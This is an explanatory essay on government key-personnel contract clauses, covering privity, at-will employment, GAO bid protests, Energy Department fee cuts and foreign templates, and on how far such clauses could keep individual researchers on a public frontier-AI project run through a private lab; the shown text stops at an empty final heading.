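# Key-personnel clauses and the limits of contractually retaining individual researchers

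## What is a key-personnel clause, and whom does it bind?

A key-personnel clause is a contract term that lists, by name or by post, the people a buyer considers essential to the work. It requires the contractor to give notice and get approval before removing, replacing or reassigning any of these key people. Governments use such clauses when they are paying for expertise that only a few people have. The US Department of Energy, which runs much of its nuclear weapons and physics research through contractors, has its own version. *915.408-70 Key personnel clause*, the department's rule on when to use it, calls for the clause in contracts whose success depends largely on what specific people know.

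Suppose a government funds and directs a public project to develop frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, and hires a private company as its contractor lab. Officials chose this lab over its rivals because of twelve researchers who know how to make very large training runs work, and the contract names all twelve. Eight months in, one of them tells her manager that she is leaving at the end of the week. The lab did not move her or push her out, and would pay a good deal to keep her. Although the government has a signed contract that names her, she can still leave.

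### Three relations, two contracts

The government has a contract with the lab, and the lab has one with the researcher, but the government and the researcher normally have no contract with each other.

The contracting officer is the official with authority to sign, change and enforce the first contract on the government's behalf. *1.602-1 Authority*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the FAR, the rulebook for US federal purchasing), allows these officers to bind the government only within the authority delegated to them in writing. If a key person is about to move and the project's chief scientist informally tells the lab that a replacement sounds fine, the lab still needs the contracting officer's approval.

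Research contracts often reimburse costs, because nobody can price a discovery in advance. The lab spends money on salaries, computing and electricity, and the government pays back whatever the contract allows. The government also pays a fee, which is the contractor's profit. A hypothetical lab with $900 million in reimbursable costs and a $40 million fee would receive $940 million. Taxpayers therefore covered the salary of the researcher who resigned, perhaps all of it. But she owed the government no work, because the government paid the lab and the lab paid her.

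Under a management and operating contract, an outside organisation runs a government-owned or government-controlled research or production site on the government's behalf. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. *Subpart 17.6* of the FAR describes a special, close relationship between the government and the contractor's personnel, and provides for an orderly handover of people and work if the contractor changes. It also recognises that the government often has little room to replace the contractor, because the work is so unusual. But the scientists are still the contractor's employees and are free to resign. The model also fits a commercial AI lab poorly, because it expects the public work to be wholly or largely separate from the contractor's other business. A company that sells its models to the general public could hardly manage that without splitting itself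 in two.

The second contract, between lab and researcher, does little to keep the researcher at the lab. Most employment in the United States is at-will, so either side may end it at any time. The employer may not dismiss someone for a reason the law forbids, such as race or religion, but the worker needs no reason to leave. According to Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, an at-will employee has no legal duty to give even the customary two weeks' notice. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies work and wages and is critical of at-will employment, calls it nearly the opposite of a contract because neither side promises to continue. Researchers do sign binding agreements about secrecy and inventions when they join a lab, but the institute is right about the lack of a promise to continue, and the researcher in the example never promised the lab that she would stay. Many other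 countries require notice, so a lab's London staff may owe it weeks or months, which delays a departure but doesn't prevent it.

The government could offer the researcher a civil service job, which she could decline, but US rules discourage it from buying her services directly by contract. Under *37.104 Personal services contracts*, agencies must normally hire their employees directly under the civil service laws. Contracting for a person's services circumvents those laws unless Congress has authorised it, as it has for some purposes, including individual experts and consultants. The test for a personal services contract is whether officials exercise relatively continuous supervision and control over the contractor's people. Officials can order a specific result and reject poor work without meeting that test, but they probably meet it if they run the team day by day.

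The ban seems likely to last. *FAR Overhaul*, the shortened text that agencies now use, keeps it and also instructs them to avoid making contractor personnel look like government employees. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that the formal rewrite proposed in June 2026 leaves that part mostly unchanged.

The government wants to direct the research in a public AI project closely, which is much of the reason for having a public project. But the more an agency directs individual researchers, the closer it comes to an arrangement that it may not make without statutory authority. The government therefore usually contracts with a firm that supplies the researchers, and exercises its control over them through that firm.

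### Why the lab's promise stops at the lab

The relevant principle is privity of contract, under which a contract creates rights and duties only for the parties who made it. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press divides the doctrine into two rules: an outsider cannot sue for a benefit that the contract was meant to give him, and the parties cannot impose a burden on an outsider. The rule about benefits has drawn heavy criticism, and courts and legislatures in several countries have loosened it. The rule about burdens has held up much better, because without it two strangers could sign away a third person's labour.

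A contract binds only its parties, a rule the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). An employee of the restaurant chain had agreed to take any dispute with it to private arbitration. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued the chain and sought compensation for him, the chain tried to hold the agency to his agreement. The Court refused, writing, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." By the same rule, a key-personnel clause does not bind the worker it names, because the contract is between the government and the employer and the worker never signed it.

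Being named in the contract does not bind a researcher to it, because the list of key people describes what the lab has promised to supply. She may have agreed to let her employer use her name in a bid, but that is not a promise to the buyer that she will stay for five years. If she signs a promise directly with the government, she becomes a party to that agreement, and the question is then what a court would do if she broke it.

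The lab's promise still binds the lab, even though privity keeps the contract from binding the researcher. A firm may lawfully promise that someone else will do something, and it is liable if that person doesn't. Depending on the terms, the government might cut the fee, demand a better replacement or end the contract. This gives the lab a reason to keep its researchers content and to think about successors before it needs them. The clause shifts some of the loss from a departure onto the lab, but the researcher still decides whether to leave.

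Even if a court let the government enforce the employment contract in the lab's place, the government would have only the lab's rights against the researcher. Because she is an at-will employee, those rights don't include a right to her work next month. The government would have a claim on her time only if she had made two promises, one to stay and one that runs to the government, and ordinarily she has made neither.

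### Reassignment, dismissal and resignation

A project can lose a key person in three ways: the lab reassigns them to other work, the lab dismisses them, or they resign. A key-personnel clause gives quite different degrees of control over each.

Key-personnel clauses are best suited to reassignment. A contractor lab with a commercial business always has some incentive to move its best people to whatever earns most, and a researcher who brings in a modest fee on public work may be worth far more on the next product. Without a clause, the lab could win the contract by naming twelve famous researchers and staff it with others a month later. With one, the lab must justify the move and propose a replacement for the government's approval, which the contracting officer can refuse. If the lab moves the researcher anyway, it breaches the contract, and it can reverse the move because the researcher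 is still its employee.

Dismissal is the lab's decision too, so a clause can require approval for it. Buyers have good reason not to insist on this in every case, since few governments would want a laboratory director to stay at a weapons site while his removal for misconduct awaited approval. The Energy Department's clause, *952.215-70 Key personnel* (2024), lets a contractor remove someone immediately over competence, conduct or integrity, provided it notifies the contracting officer before or when it does so. However a clause is drafted, if a lab fires a key person without the required approval, the firing normally still takes effect between the lab and that person. The government then has a complaint against the lab but does not get the researcher back.

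A key-personnel clause can govern who replaces a researcher and how soon, but it cannot prevent the researcher from resigning. When a researcher resigns, the lab has made no decision for the contracting officer to refuse, and the researcher owes the officer no explanation. Drafters of these clauses have long accepted this. The Environmental Protection Agency's *1552.237-72 Key personnel* (1984) forbids substitutions during the first ninety days of work except for illness, death or termination of employment, the last of which is broad enough to include resignation. In those cases the contractor only has to report the event promptly and propose a replacement.

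In practice these cases overlap. Suppose a researcher has grown tired of the public work, asks the lab for a different project, and mentions that she has an offer elsewhere. The lab applies to reassign her. The contracting officer has full formal power to refuse, but the researcher may then resign, and the project would lose even the occasional hour of advice she might have given had she stayed at the lab. A refusal works only on someone who would rather stay on the government's terms than leave. The clause is therefore weakest for researchers with excellent offers elsewhere, who are likely to be the people a government most wants to name as key personnel.

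### Why AI raises the question

Several proposals for public control of frontier AI would hire the existing private labs rather than replace them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a project owned by a group of mostly democratic countries, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) The project would contract out development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

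In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) argues for a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. The model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors developed the F-35 for the United States and a group of allies. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the US government has had little practice at either in decades. It would therefore want the companies as active and willing partners.

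Belfield counts talent, along with chips, data and energy, among the resources that a public project would need and that a few large companies mostly hold. A company can commit the chips it owns to a public project for the length of a contract, but it can commit its researchers, who work at will, only until they resign. Belfield also expects that companies could always withdraw from such a partnership if they came to dislike it. Their employees can also resign while the company remains in the partnership.

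Researchers do seem to use their freedom to leave. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that what a handful of specific researchers know separates the leading labs from the middle of the pack. jhallard calls this talent "extremely mobile", in part because of California's law on noncompetes, which are promises not to work for a competitor. This is one insider's judgement, and how much any lab depends on a few individuals is open to dispute. Their mobility is easier to observe. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, was going to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic. Google is one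 of the richest employers in the world and had strong commercial reasons to keep them.

A researcher who quits may also leave the industry instead of joining a rival, and a restriction on working for competitors would not prevent that. Digital Journal's *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reports on a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives in the race to build AI that can improve itself.

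## How are key people named in a bid and replaced during the contract?

The key people in a government contract are usually those named in the winning bid. In its request for proposals, an agency describes the work, explains how it will compare offers, and asks each bidder who would fill the most important posts. The Department of Energy's *Part 15* (2026), which sets out the rewritten FAR rules for negotiated contracts, requires agencies to weigh quality in every competition and lists personnel qualifications as one way to do so. An agency can also decide in advance to take the highest-rated proposal at any fair and reasonable price. A government that wanted the best AI lab and cared little about the cost might buy this way, and a dozen résumés could then decide a contract worth billions of dollars.

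### Résumés and letters of commitment

A bidder normally supports each name with a résumé and a letter of commitment. The résumé shows that the person has the experience the agency asked for. The letter is a signed statement that the person intends to work on the contract if the bidder wins. Agencies ask for the letter because a bidder can easily obtain a résumé, and it doesn't show whether the person plans to take the job. Some of the people named in a bid don't yet work for the bidder. They may work for a subcontractor, or for the firm that holds the current contract, and have only a job offer from the bidder that depends on it winning the contract.

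The agency scores the key people named in a bid on the assumption that they will do the work. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, their experience is sometimes the most heavily weighted part of a proposal. But unless its wording goes further, a letter of commitment is only evidence of what a person intended when they signed it, not a promise that they will still be there a year into the work.

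### When a named person leaves before the award

Suppose the lab submits its bid in March with twelve letters of commitment. In July, one of the researchers who signed takes a job at a rival, and the agency does not expect to choose a winner until October. Ogletree Deakins mentions that bidders sometimes wait more than a year for a decision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, hears protests from bidders who think a contract went to the wrong firm. Over many protests, it has developed a rule that a bidder that knows a proposed key person has become unavailable must generally tell the contracting agency, even after submitting its proposal. The reason, according to GAO's *Regency Technologies* (2026), is that no firm should win a contract on a knowing, material misrepresentation. The March bid was true when the lab sent it. If the lab learns in July that the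 researcher has left and doesn't tell the agency, it is asking the agency to rely on something it knows to be false. The FAR itself imposes no such duty, according to Ogletree Deakins, so the rule rests on GAO's own decisions.

A lab can lose the contract by telling the agency that a researcher named in its bid has left. *Offerors' Duty to Notify the Government of Key Personnel Changes* (Rawat, 2025) explains that résumés count as a material requirement if the agency asked for them, so the agency may assess the bid as submitted and reject it. The agency could instead let the lab name a replacement, but that changes a material part of the proposal. Ogletree Deakins points out that the agency would then have to open discussions with the other bidders and let them revise their proposals too. An official near the end of a long competition therefore has good reason to refuse a replacement.

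The US Court of Federal Claims, where a losing bidder can sue instead of going to GAO, has accepted this outcome. Jackson Kelly's *Changing Key Personnel After Proposal Submission* describes the court's decision in a case involving Chenega. The agency had warned bidders that it planned to choose a winner without discussions, and they knew that a letter of commitment could be decisive. Chenega argued that it was unfair to punish a bidder for something outside its control. The court answered that every bidder had run the same risk, and that the agency could refuse a substitution even if it might have made a cheaper proposal the better one.

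A judge of the same court later rejected GAO's rule itself. In *Golden IT Solutions v. United States* (2022), a losing bidder complained that the winner had not disclosed that a key person left after it submitted its offer. The judge found no legal basis for a general duty to keep a submitted proposal up to date, so what matters on that view is whether the bidder told the truth when it bid. GAO still applies its rule, however. A losing bidder can choose where to complain, so one that learns a rival hid a departure will normally go to GAO.

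The government has also proposed changing the rules on talking to bidders. It published a new draft of Part 15 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19. In *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), Wiley Rein expects changes to how agencies communicate with contractors during a competition to have some of the biggest effects on them. If officials could discuss one researcher's departure with one bidder without reopening the whole competition, a lab would have less reason to stay silent about it.

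### What the bidder has to know

GAO's rule applies only when the bidder actually knew that the person was unavailable, and GAO has been lenient on this point in two recent decisions. In Regency Technologies, the US Defense Logistics Agency was selling electronic scrap to a recycling company. A losing bidder found LinkedIn profiles suggesting that two of the winner's proposed compliance staff had taken new jobs in February and March 2025, about six months before the September award. GAO denied the protest. The two people worked for the winner's subcontractor, and nothing showed that they had told the winner they were leaving. GAO did not accept that LinkedIn profiles alone proved they were unavailable, let alone that the winner knew.

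*GAO Finds Key Person "Available" Despite Accepting Employment with a Different Company* (O'Sullivan and Schabes, 2025) describes another case, in which the winning bidder knew that its proposed programme manager had taken a job elsewhere. GAO still counted him as available in its December 2025 decision, *FYI – For Your Information, Inc.* It relied on an email in which he said he had taken the job "to ensure stability for myself and my family" but was not "closing the door on the opportunity", and on the employment agreement he signed after the award to do the work.

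This is fair to people who can hardly turn down other work for a year while officials compare bids. It also means a government may sign a contract naming someone who already works elsewhere, and may not find out until the work starts. A frontier lab would find it harder than the recycler did to claim it didn't know that someone had left, since its researchers work for it directly and the press often reports their departures. But a lab could still rely on the FYI decision if the researcher had said she might come back.

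A bidder can also name people it never meant to supply, which procurement lawyers call bait and switch. GAO objects to the deception but has allowed staff changes after an award when it found none. The Government Contractor (2018), a legal periodical, describes a 2000 decision in which the winner replaced some of its proposed staff after the award. GAO upheld the award because the replacements had the same qualifications and skill level, and there was no evidence that the winner had misled the agency. Officials can check whether qualifications match fairly easily for a project manager, but that test is much weaker for a researcher whose value lies in what she learned from particular training runs, because little of that appears on a résumé.

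Losing bidders do most of the enforcement, since they notice when named people leave, file the protests and pay the lawyers. A public AI project might not have any losing bidders, because only a few companies could do the work and the government might approach one of them directly. Under the Department of Energy's text, agencies are to remove unnecessary evaluation factors and instructions from noncompetitive requests like this. Officials negotiating with a single lab would therefore have to do the checking themselves, for example by asking each named researcher to confirm their plans in the week before the contract is signed.

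### Three people in two bids

*AFCO Global Solutions* (2026), which concerns a telephone call centre, is the most useful recent GAO decision for understanding competition for AI researchers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, wanted a contractor to answer its calls, including emergency ones. NIH asked for résumés and letters of commitment for four key posts and received 23 quotations. AFCO, which already ran the call centre, quoted about $9.35 million. Its rival cFocus quoted about $8.5 million and won.

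AFCO and cFocus named the same three people in their quotations, as project manager, call centre supervisor and team lead. AFCO's letters of commitment stated that each was "NOT available for proposal by any other firm", but cFocus also had signed letters from all three. NIH gave both companies its top rating for key personnel.

AFCO protested that NIH should have noticed the contradiction and resolved it before choosing. GAO disagreed in July 2026 because the signed letters gave cFocus a reasonable basis for offering these people, and AFCO had no evidence that any of them had withdrawn from cFocus's bid. GAO treated the promise of exclusivity like a noncompete and would not review whether anyone had broken it, because that is a private dispute. GAO might have ruled differently if one of the three had clearly told cFocus that they would not work for it, since GAO had upheld an earlier protest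 on facts like those.

The overlap went well beyond the key posts. cFocus had named 19 current and 4 former call-centre workers and supplied a signed letter from every person it planned to use. NIH counted this in cFocus's favour because it promised continuity. AFCO complained that cFocus's plan was "simply to steal" its employees, but GAO replied that it is neither unusual nor inherently improper for a new contractor to recruit from the old one. GAO also found that NIH had marked AFCO down for lacking a handover plan when cFocus lacked one too, but concluded that correcting the error would not have changed the result.

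Signing two letters was a sensible precaution for the three workers, since they could keep their jobs whichever company won. The decision is uncomfortable for an AI lab, because a rival could persuade half of the lab's training team to sign letters that take effect only if the rival wins, and officials could treat that plan as a strength. Even if the lab's own letters required exclusivity, that might not stop the government from accepting the rival's bid. The lab would have to sue the researchers or the rival in an ordinary court.

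A government that cares more about the team than the company may welcome this, because it can change contractors and keep many of the same people, provided they want to move. But the letters in AFCO's bid did not keep anyone at AFCO, and there is no reason to think cFocus's letters would work any better if another employer tried to hire them.

### Replacing a key person during the contract

After the award, the contract governs approval of changes to key personnel. Under the December 2024 text of the Energy Department's *952.215-70 Key personnel*, the contractor must get the contracting officer's written approval before "removing, replacing, or diverting" a key person (diverting means moving someone to other work). The contractor must notify the officer reasonably in advance, justify the change, and send the résumé of any proposed substitute.

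Suppose the lab wants to move its head of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, to a commercial product. It writes to the contracting officer, explains why, and sends the résumé of the deputy it would like to promote. The officer would sensibly ask the project's own scientists whether the deputy can do the job, because contracting officers specialize in purchasing. The head of pretraining stays in her role until the officer approves the change in writing. The clause sets no deadline for the officer to answer and no standard that the substitute must meet, so the officer has considerable discretion and the lab can't be sure when it can make the change.

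Under the misconduct exception, a lab that suspected a researcher of leaking model weights could lock her out immediately and notify the contracting officer at the same time. The lab could not properly use the exception to move a productive researcher to a more profitable team.

The list of key people can change during the contract if both sides agree. This matters for AI research, where people essential to one generation of models may be less important to the next. Changes must also go to a security office if they affect key people connected to a facility clearance, the government's permission for a contractor's site to handle classified material.

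The template lists key people by post, with programme manager, laboratory director and project manager as examples. A list of posts stays current when someone new takes over. But the examples are all senior managers, so a public AI project that filled in the template in the usual way might list the lab's chief executive and programme director and leave out the engineer who knows why the last large training run failed. Officials would have to find out who such people are, and the lab might be reluctant to tell them. Listing posts also makes less sense when the government wants a particular person for what she knows rather than for the post she holds.

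In June 2026 the Department of Energy issued a class deviation, which changes the wording its officials use without waiting for a formal amendment to the regulation. *PF 2026-57 Class Deviation to DEAR Part 915* (2026) presents it as part of the wider FAR rewrite and of an effort to use plainer language. Most of the edits to the key-personnel clause only simplify the wording. The department's *Part 915—Contracting by Negotiation* now describes key people as essential "for contract performance", where they used to be essential to the work, and lets the parties update the list at any time by agreement. It still requires a justification, résumés and written approval.

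The useful change lets the contracting officer insert a minimum number of days' notice. A public project could ask for ninety days' notice before the lab moves a researcher, which would leave time to examine a substitute and for the two researchers to work together. But if a researcher resigns with a week's notice, the lab can't give the project ninety days. Read strictly, a long minimum could even delay the replacement of someone who resigned, because the lab must also give notice before replacing a key person. An officer who sets a minimum should add an exception for people who have already left.

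### Other agencies and the lack of a common clause

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States, uses a clause that better covers a person who gradually withdraws from the work. The contractor must notify the contracting officer immediately if a key person becomes unavailable for any reason for more than thirty consecutive working days, or is expected to put in substantially less effort than planned. The replacement must have at least substantially equal ability and qualifications, and the contracting officer must agree to the change.

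The commission's wording on reduced effort would be valuable in a contract with a commercial AI lab. A lab could keep a famous researcher on the government's list while she spent four days a week on the company's next product. Under the Energy Department's wording, the two sides could argue about whether she had been diverted. The commission's wording covers her situation directly, although officials would still need a way to know how she spends her time.

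The Environmental Protection Agency's clause bars substitutions during the first ninety days, except in cases of illness, death or termination of employment. This is a good defence against bait and switch, since a bidder that wins with impressive names must use them for at least three months. When one of the exceptions applies, the contractor has fifteen calendar days to report what happened and propose someone else. After the ninety days, it must send an explanation and the substitute's résumé at least fifteen days before any permanent change. The agency promises a decision within fifteen days of receiving everything it needs.

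Ninety days is short for an AI project, because planning, running and evaluating a large training run can take longer. A government could instead tie the period to a milestone, such as the end of the first major run. That would at least stop the lab from moving people for its own convenience partway through.

There appears to be no government-wide key-personnel clause that would remove these differences. The rewritten Part 15 covers how to judge the qualifications of a bidder's staff but has no section on replacing them. The closest provision in the older FAR text was a clause requiring architects and engineers to get written consent before substituting outside consultants agreed on in negotiations. Otherwise, agencies have written their own clauses. A US-led AI project could therefore choose its own wording, and could combine the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on reduced effort with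 the Environmental Protection Agency's early freeze on replacements.

### Forms that an international project could borrow

A project owned by several countries might not want to use American purchasing rules. Under the British government's Model Services Contract, a template for large and complex service contracts, the supplier may not remove or replace people in "key roles" without the government's consent, which the government must not unreasonably withhold or delay. No consent is needed if the person resigns, retires, dies, or goes on maternity or long-term sick leave. The supplier must not leave a key role vacant for more than ten working days, and for planned changes it must arrange for the old and new holders to work together for a period.

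This template addresses resignation more directly than the Energy Department's clause, because it lists resignation as an event the supplier cannot control and covers what should happen next. The ten-day limit would suit an AI lab badly. A call centre can find a new supervisor in two weeks, but a lab that lost one of the few people able to direct a frontier training run could fill the role on paper in that time, probably with the person's deputy, and still spend most of a year looking for someone as good.

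The World Bank's standard contract for consultants, which governments use when hiring them for projects the bank finances, is stricter about why a change may happen. The consulting firm may replace a key expert only if the client agrees or the cause is outside the firm's reasonable control, such as death or medical incapacity. It must supply someone with equivalent or better qualifications at the same rate of pay. The bank applies a similar test before the contract is signed, and a firm that cannot confirm its key experts when negotiations begin may lose the award. A resignation would often count as outside the firm's control, but a firm that drove someone away by cutting their salary would have a weaker argument.

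Requiring a replacement to be paid at the same rate protects the client in ordinary consulting, where a firm might otherwise use a departure to raise its price. But in AI, the market price of a top researcher may have risen a great deal since the lab signed the contract, so the requirement could push the lab towards a cheaper, less capable substitute or leave it to pay the difference.

The European Commission has used a different approach for the services it buys under its foreign aid programmes. Its general conditions for service contracts require approval for changes in key experts, and oblige the contractor to propose a replacement when an expert falls ill, resigns or leaves for another reason beyond the contractor's control. The replacement must have at least equivalent qualifications and experience and may not cost more. The contractor pays any extra costs of the change.

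The bidding stage is more unusual. The Commission has had each key expert sign a statement of exclusivity and availability, agreeing to appear in only one bid and confirming that they are able and willing to work for the planned period. The Commission can exclude an expert who signs for two bidders from the competition, and may also reject the bids. Under the statement, an expert who is unavailable at the start without a good excuse, such as illness, may also lose access to other EU-funded contracts. If these rules had applied in AFCO, the call centre workers' precaution could have lost both companies the contract.

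Unlike the American clauses, this statement applies directly to the expert, who signs it and may suffer the penalty. But it falls far short of obliging the expert to work. Exclusion from public contracts is a serious threat to a freelance consultant who earns most of their living from EU projects. A researcher with offers from three AI companies may never want another public contract, and so may not mind being excluded. The statement also focuses on the competition and the start of the work, whereas losing researchers in the third year would be at least as serious a problem for a public AI project.

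### Refusing a replacement after a resignation

In the earlier example, a researcher leaves at the end of the week, and the lab informs the contracting officer and proposes her deputy as the replacement. Under the Energy Department's clause, the officer may refuse, which legally bars the lab from installing the deputy as the approved holder of the post. The refusal doesn't stop the researcher from starting her new job the following week.

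If the officer refuses the replacement, the lab might try harder to win her back if it had been reluctant to match an offer. But if the lab had already offered her everything it could, a letter from the government to her former employer gives her no reason to return. Someone still has to watch the training run, so in practice the deputy will probably do much of the work without the title while the officer and the lab argue. On a contract that reimburses costs, the government keeps paying for the rest of the team while they wait for a decision.

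Refusing a proposed replacement is more useful when the lab has somebody better. Suppose the lab proposes the deputy because it wants to keep the company's second-best expert working on consumer products. By turning down the deputy, the officer can press the lab to offer the expert instead. The government could not keep the person who left, but it still has a say in how the lab uses those who remain. This works only if the expert accepts the move, since she can resign too.

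The officer's right to refuse a replacement is also less useful when there are few plausible candidates. An officer replacing an ordinary programme manager can reject three people and expect a fourth. But for some parts of frontier research, the lab may have only one candidate who understands the system at all, and both sides will know it. The officer then has little practical power to refuse an imperfect replacement, because doing so would leave the post empty.

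The parties could make some of these decisions before anyone leaves. The Energy Department's clause already lets them add people to the list by agreement at any time, so they could name a deputy for each important researcher and assess that deputy while the researcher is still there to help. The lab would have to use some of its best people's time to prepare for departures that might never happen.

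## What does the contractor lose when a key person leaves?

A contractor that loses a key person may also lose part of its fee and, in the worst case, the contract. The Department of Energy's standard key-personnel clause doesn't set an amount that the contractor owes if a key person leaves or if it moves one without approval. An officer relying on that clause alone would have to use the government's general remedies for breach of contract and show what the breach cost. Several of the department's larger contracts therefore add a second clause that sets the amount in advance.

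### A fixed cut in the fee

The clearest example is clause H-2070, Alternate I, in the Department of Energy's tender to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil. The tender's *Special Contract Requirements* allow officials to permanently cut the contractor's earned fee by $600,000 each time a key person is "removed, replaced, or diverted" within two years of taking the post. The amount is the same for every key person, including the project manager. The signed version, *Contract No. 89243525CCR000073* (2025), keeps these terms.

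The cut can apply even if the contracting officer approved the change. A firm that gave the required sixty days' notice and offered an excellent successor could still lose $600,000. The cut for early changes gives bidders a reason not to name people they can't keep. Approval alone is a weak defence against this bait and switch, because an officer would struggle to refuse equally qualified substitutes.

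The firm can ask the officer in writing to waive all or part of the cut, and must explain why the change happened. The officer alone decides, and the clause gives no criteria. The clause also gives officials direct access to key people, so an officer could ask a departing researcher for her own account first.

In fiscal year 2026, the petroleum contractor could earn at most about $9.3 million in fee on estimated costs of $219 million. One cut would take about 6.5% of that fee, and three would take almost a fifth. None of the fee is guaranteed, so in a poor year a cut would take a larger share of what the firm earned. The hypothetical AI lab with a $40 million fee would lose 1.5% of it to the same cut, and its commercial business would probably be worth far more than the whole contract.

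The two-year period suits a contractor that arrives at a site with a new management team. It suits an AI lab less well, because the head of pretraining may have held her job for three years before the government signed a contract. The lab could argue that her two years had already run out and the clause never covered her. A public AI project could avoid this argument by counting the two years from the first day of the contract. The period also restarts with each successor. If she left after twenty-five months, the lab would lose nothing under the clause, but if her deputy replaced her and left three months later, it could lose $600,000.

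### Whether a resignation counts

Clause H-2070 does not mention resignation, and its wording supports two readings. The contractor can argue from the standard clause that H-2070 supplements, which refers to the contractor "removing, replacing, or diverting" people. All three verbs describe the contractor's staffing decisions, which do not include an employee's resignation. On this reading, the cut is a charge for moving or dismissing people too early, so a resignation costs the contractor nothing.

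The government would point out that the sentence in H-2070 does not mention the contractor. When someone resigns and the firm installs a deputy, the firm has replaced her in the ordinary sense. The clause has no exception for resignation, illness or death, and the officer's power to waive the cut makes most sense if the clause covers some departures that were not the firm's fault.

A contract for the Idaho Cleanup Project, which deals with nuclear waste and old nuclear facilities, gives some support to the government's position. In that contract, the Department of Energy revised the same clause to exempt changes "Beyond the Contractor's Control", which it defined as events the contractor lacked the legal authority or ability to prevent. An employer has no legal authority to stop an at-will employee from resigning, so an ordinary resignation should be exempt in Idaho. This makes the missing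 exemption in the petroleum contract look deliberate, but drafters often add words only to remove doubt, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

US courts sometimes read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would help the contractor, but they also expect a bidder to ask about an obvious ambiguity before it bids. A careful firm would probably assume that a resignation could cost it $600,000 and that it would have to ask for a waiver.

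Under the government's reading, a firm that leaves the post empty has not replaced anyone, so it might avoid the cut by not hiring a successor, even though the project needs one. The Idaho contract addresses this by exposing the firm to a cut if a key post stays vacant for more than thirty days after the officer approves a change. The firm would lose no money over the resignation itself, but could if it were slow to fill the job. That seems sensible, since the firm controls its own succession planning.

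The Idaho exemption may also be too generous. If the lab breaks a promise to promote a researcher and she quits over it, a literal reading would still excuse the lab, because it had no legal authority to keep her. A public AI project could limit the exemption to resignations that the lab did not provoke. The project and the lab would then have to argue about why she left, and she might not want to help either of them.

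### What other Energy Department contracts charge

The Idaho contract lists six key people, all of them senior managers. If the firm moves one of them to other work within three years, the contract allows a cut of $1 million for the programme manager or up to $500,000 for any of the others. Moving all six in that time could cost the firm $3.5 million.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, calculates the loss differently. Under NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017) for Los Alamos National Laboratory, the contractor forfeits three years of the reimbursable salary, bonuses and relocation costs for the post, plus the associated overheads. The government reimburses at most $487,000 a year in pay for each key person, a limit that is adjusted annually. Three years at the original limit come to $1.46 million before relocation and overheads,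 more than twice the petroleum contract's sum.

The Los Alamos clause applies to fewer departures, though. The contractor forfeits the money only if it made the change without prior written approval and for reasons within its control. It loses no money for an approved reassignment, and it should lose none for a resignation. The clause covers the first three years of the contract and a replacement's first three years, so it is clear how it applies to people who held their posts before the contract began.

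Linking the sum to pay is useful because the contractor loses more when the post is more senior. But the sum is based on what the government reimburses, which may be far less than what the firm pays. If an AI lab paid a researcher several million dollars a year and the government reimbursed $487,000 of it, the lab would forfeit three years of the reimbursed amount.

The Los Alamos sum is also small compared with the contractor's profit. The available fee in the fifth year was $48.6 million, so a $1.46 million forfeiture would take about 3% of it, less than half the share that a single cut takes at the petroleum reserve. The Department of Energy (2023) lists a clause with the same title, "Key Personnel Replacement", in its contract for Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory. The department also lists one for its Nevada nuclear test site.

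### Ending the contract or lowering the price

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's clause, *2052.215-70 Key personnel* (1993), allows the contracting officer to end the contract if a suitable replacement won't arrive soon enough or if the loss of effort would impair the work. Neither ground requires the contractor to be at fault, so a resignation could end the contract even if the firm did everything it could to keep the person. The clause sets no fixed sum for the contractor to pay.

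The contracting officer can terminate for default or for the government's convenience. A termination for default treats the contractor as having failed to perform, which damages its record and may leave it owing money. A termination for convenience ends the work for the government's own reasons, and the government normally pays for what has already been done. Default would be hard to justify if a researcher resigned and the lab made a serious effort to replace her, but easier if the lab left her post empty for six months.

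The contracting officer may reduce the price or the fixed fee only if the officer finds the contractor responsible for the loss of a key person. The reduction compensates the government for the resulting delay, loss or damage. Suppose the lab moves its head of pretraining to a consumer product without approval, and the project's computers stand idle for five days at a cost of $2 million a day. The government has lost $10 million, a quarter of the lab's fee. If her deputy had taken over without any trouble, the government would have had no loss to deduct.

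This is fairer than a flat $600,000, but officials would have to prove that her move caused the idle days. Large training runs fail for many reasons, and the people best able to explain a failure work for the lab. In an ordinary resignation, the lab would also argue that it was not at fault, which would leave termination as the only remedy under this part of the clause.

Termination is a weak threat against a lab that still employs eleven of the twelve researchers the government wanted, because the government would lose those eleven as well. The threat becomes believable if another lab is ready to take over, or if so many researchers have left that the contractor can no longer do the work.

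Governments also have remedies for bad work, whoever caused it. Under the Los Alamos contract, NNSA can require the contractor to redo defective services for no additional fee, and can reduce the fee if the defect can't be corrected. If the contractor doesn't act promptly, NNSA may terminate the contract for default. Under these terms, a resignation costs the contractor money only if the work suffers.

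### How fee evaluations can punish turnover

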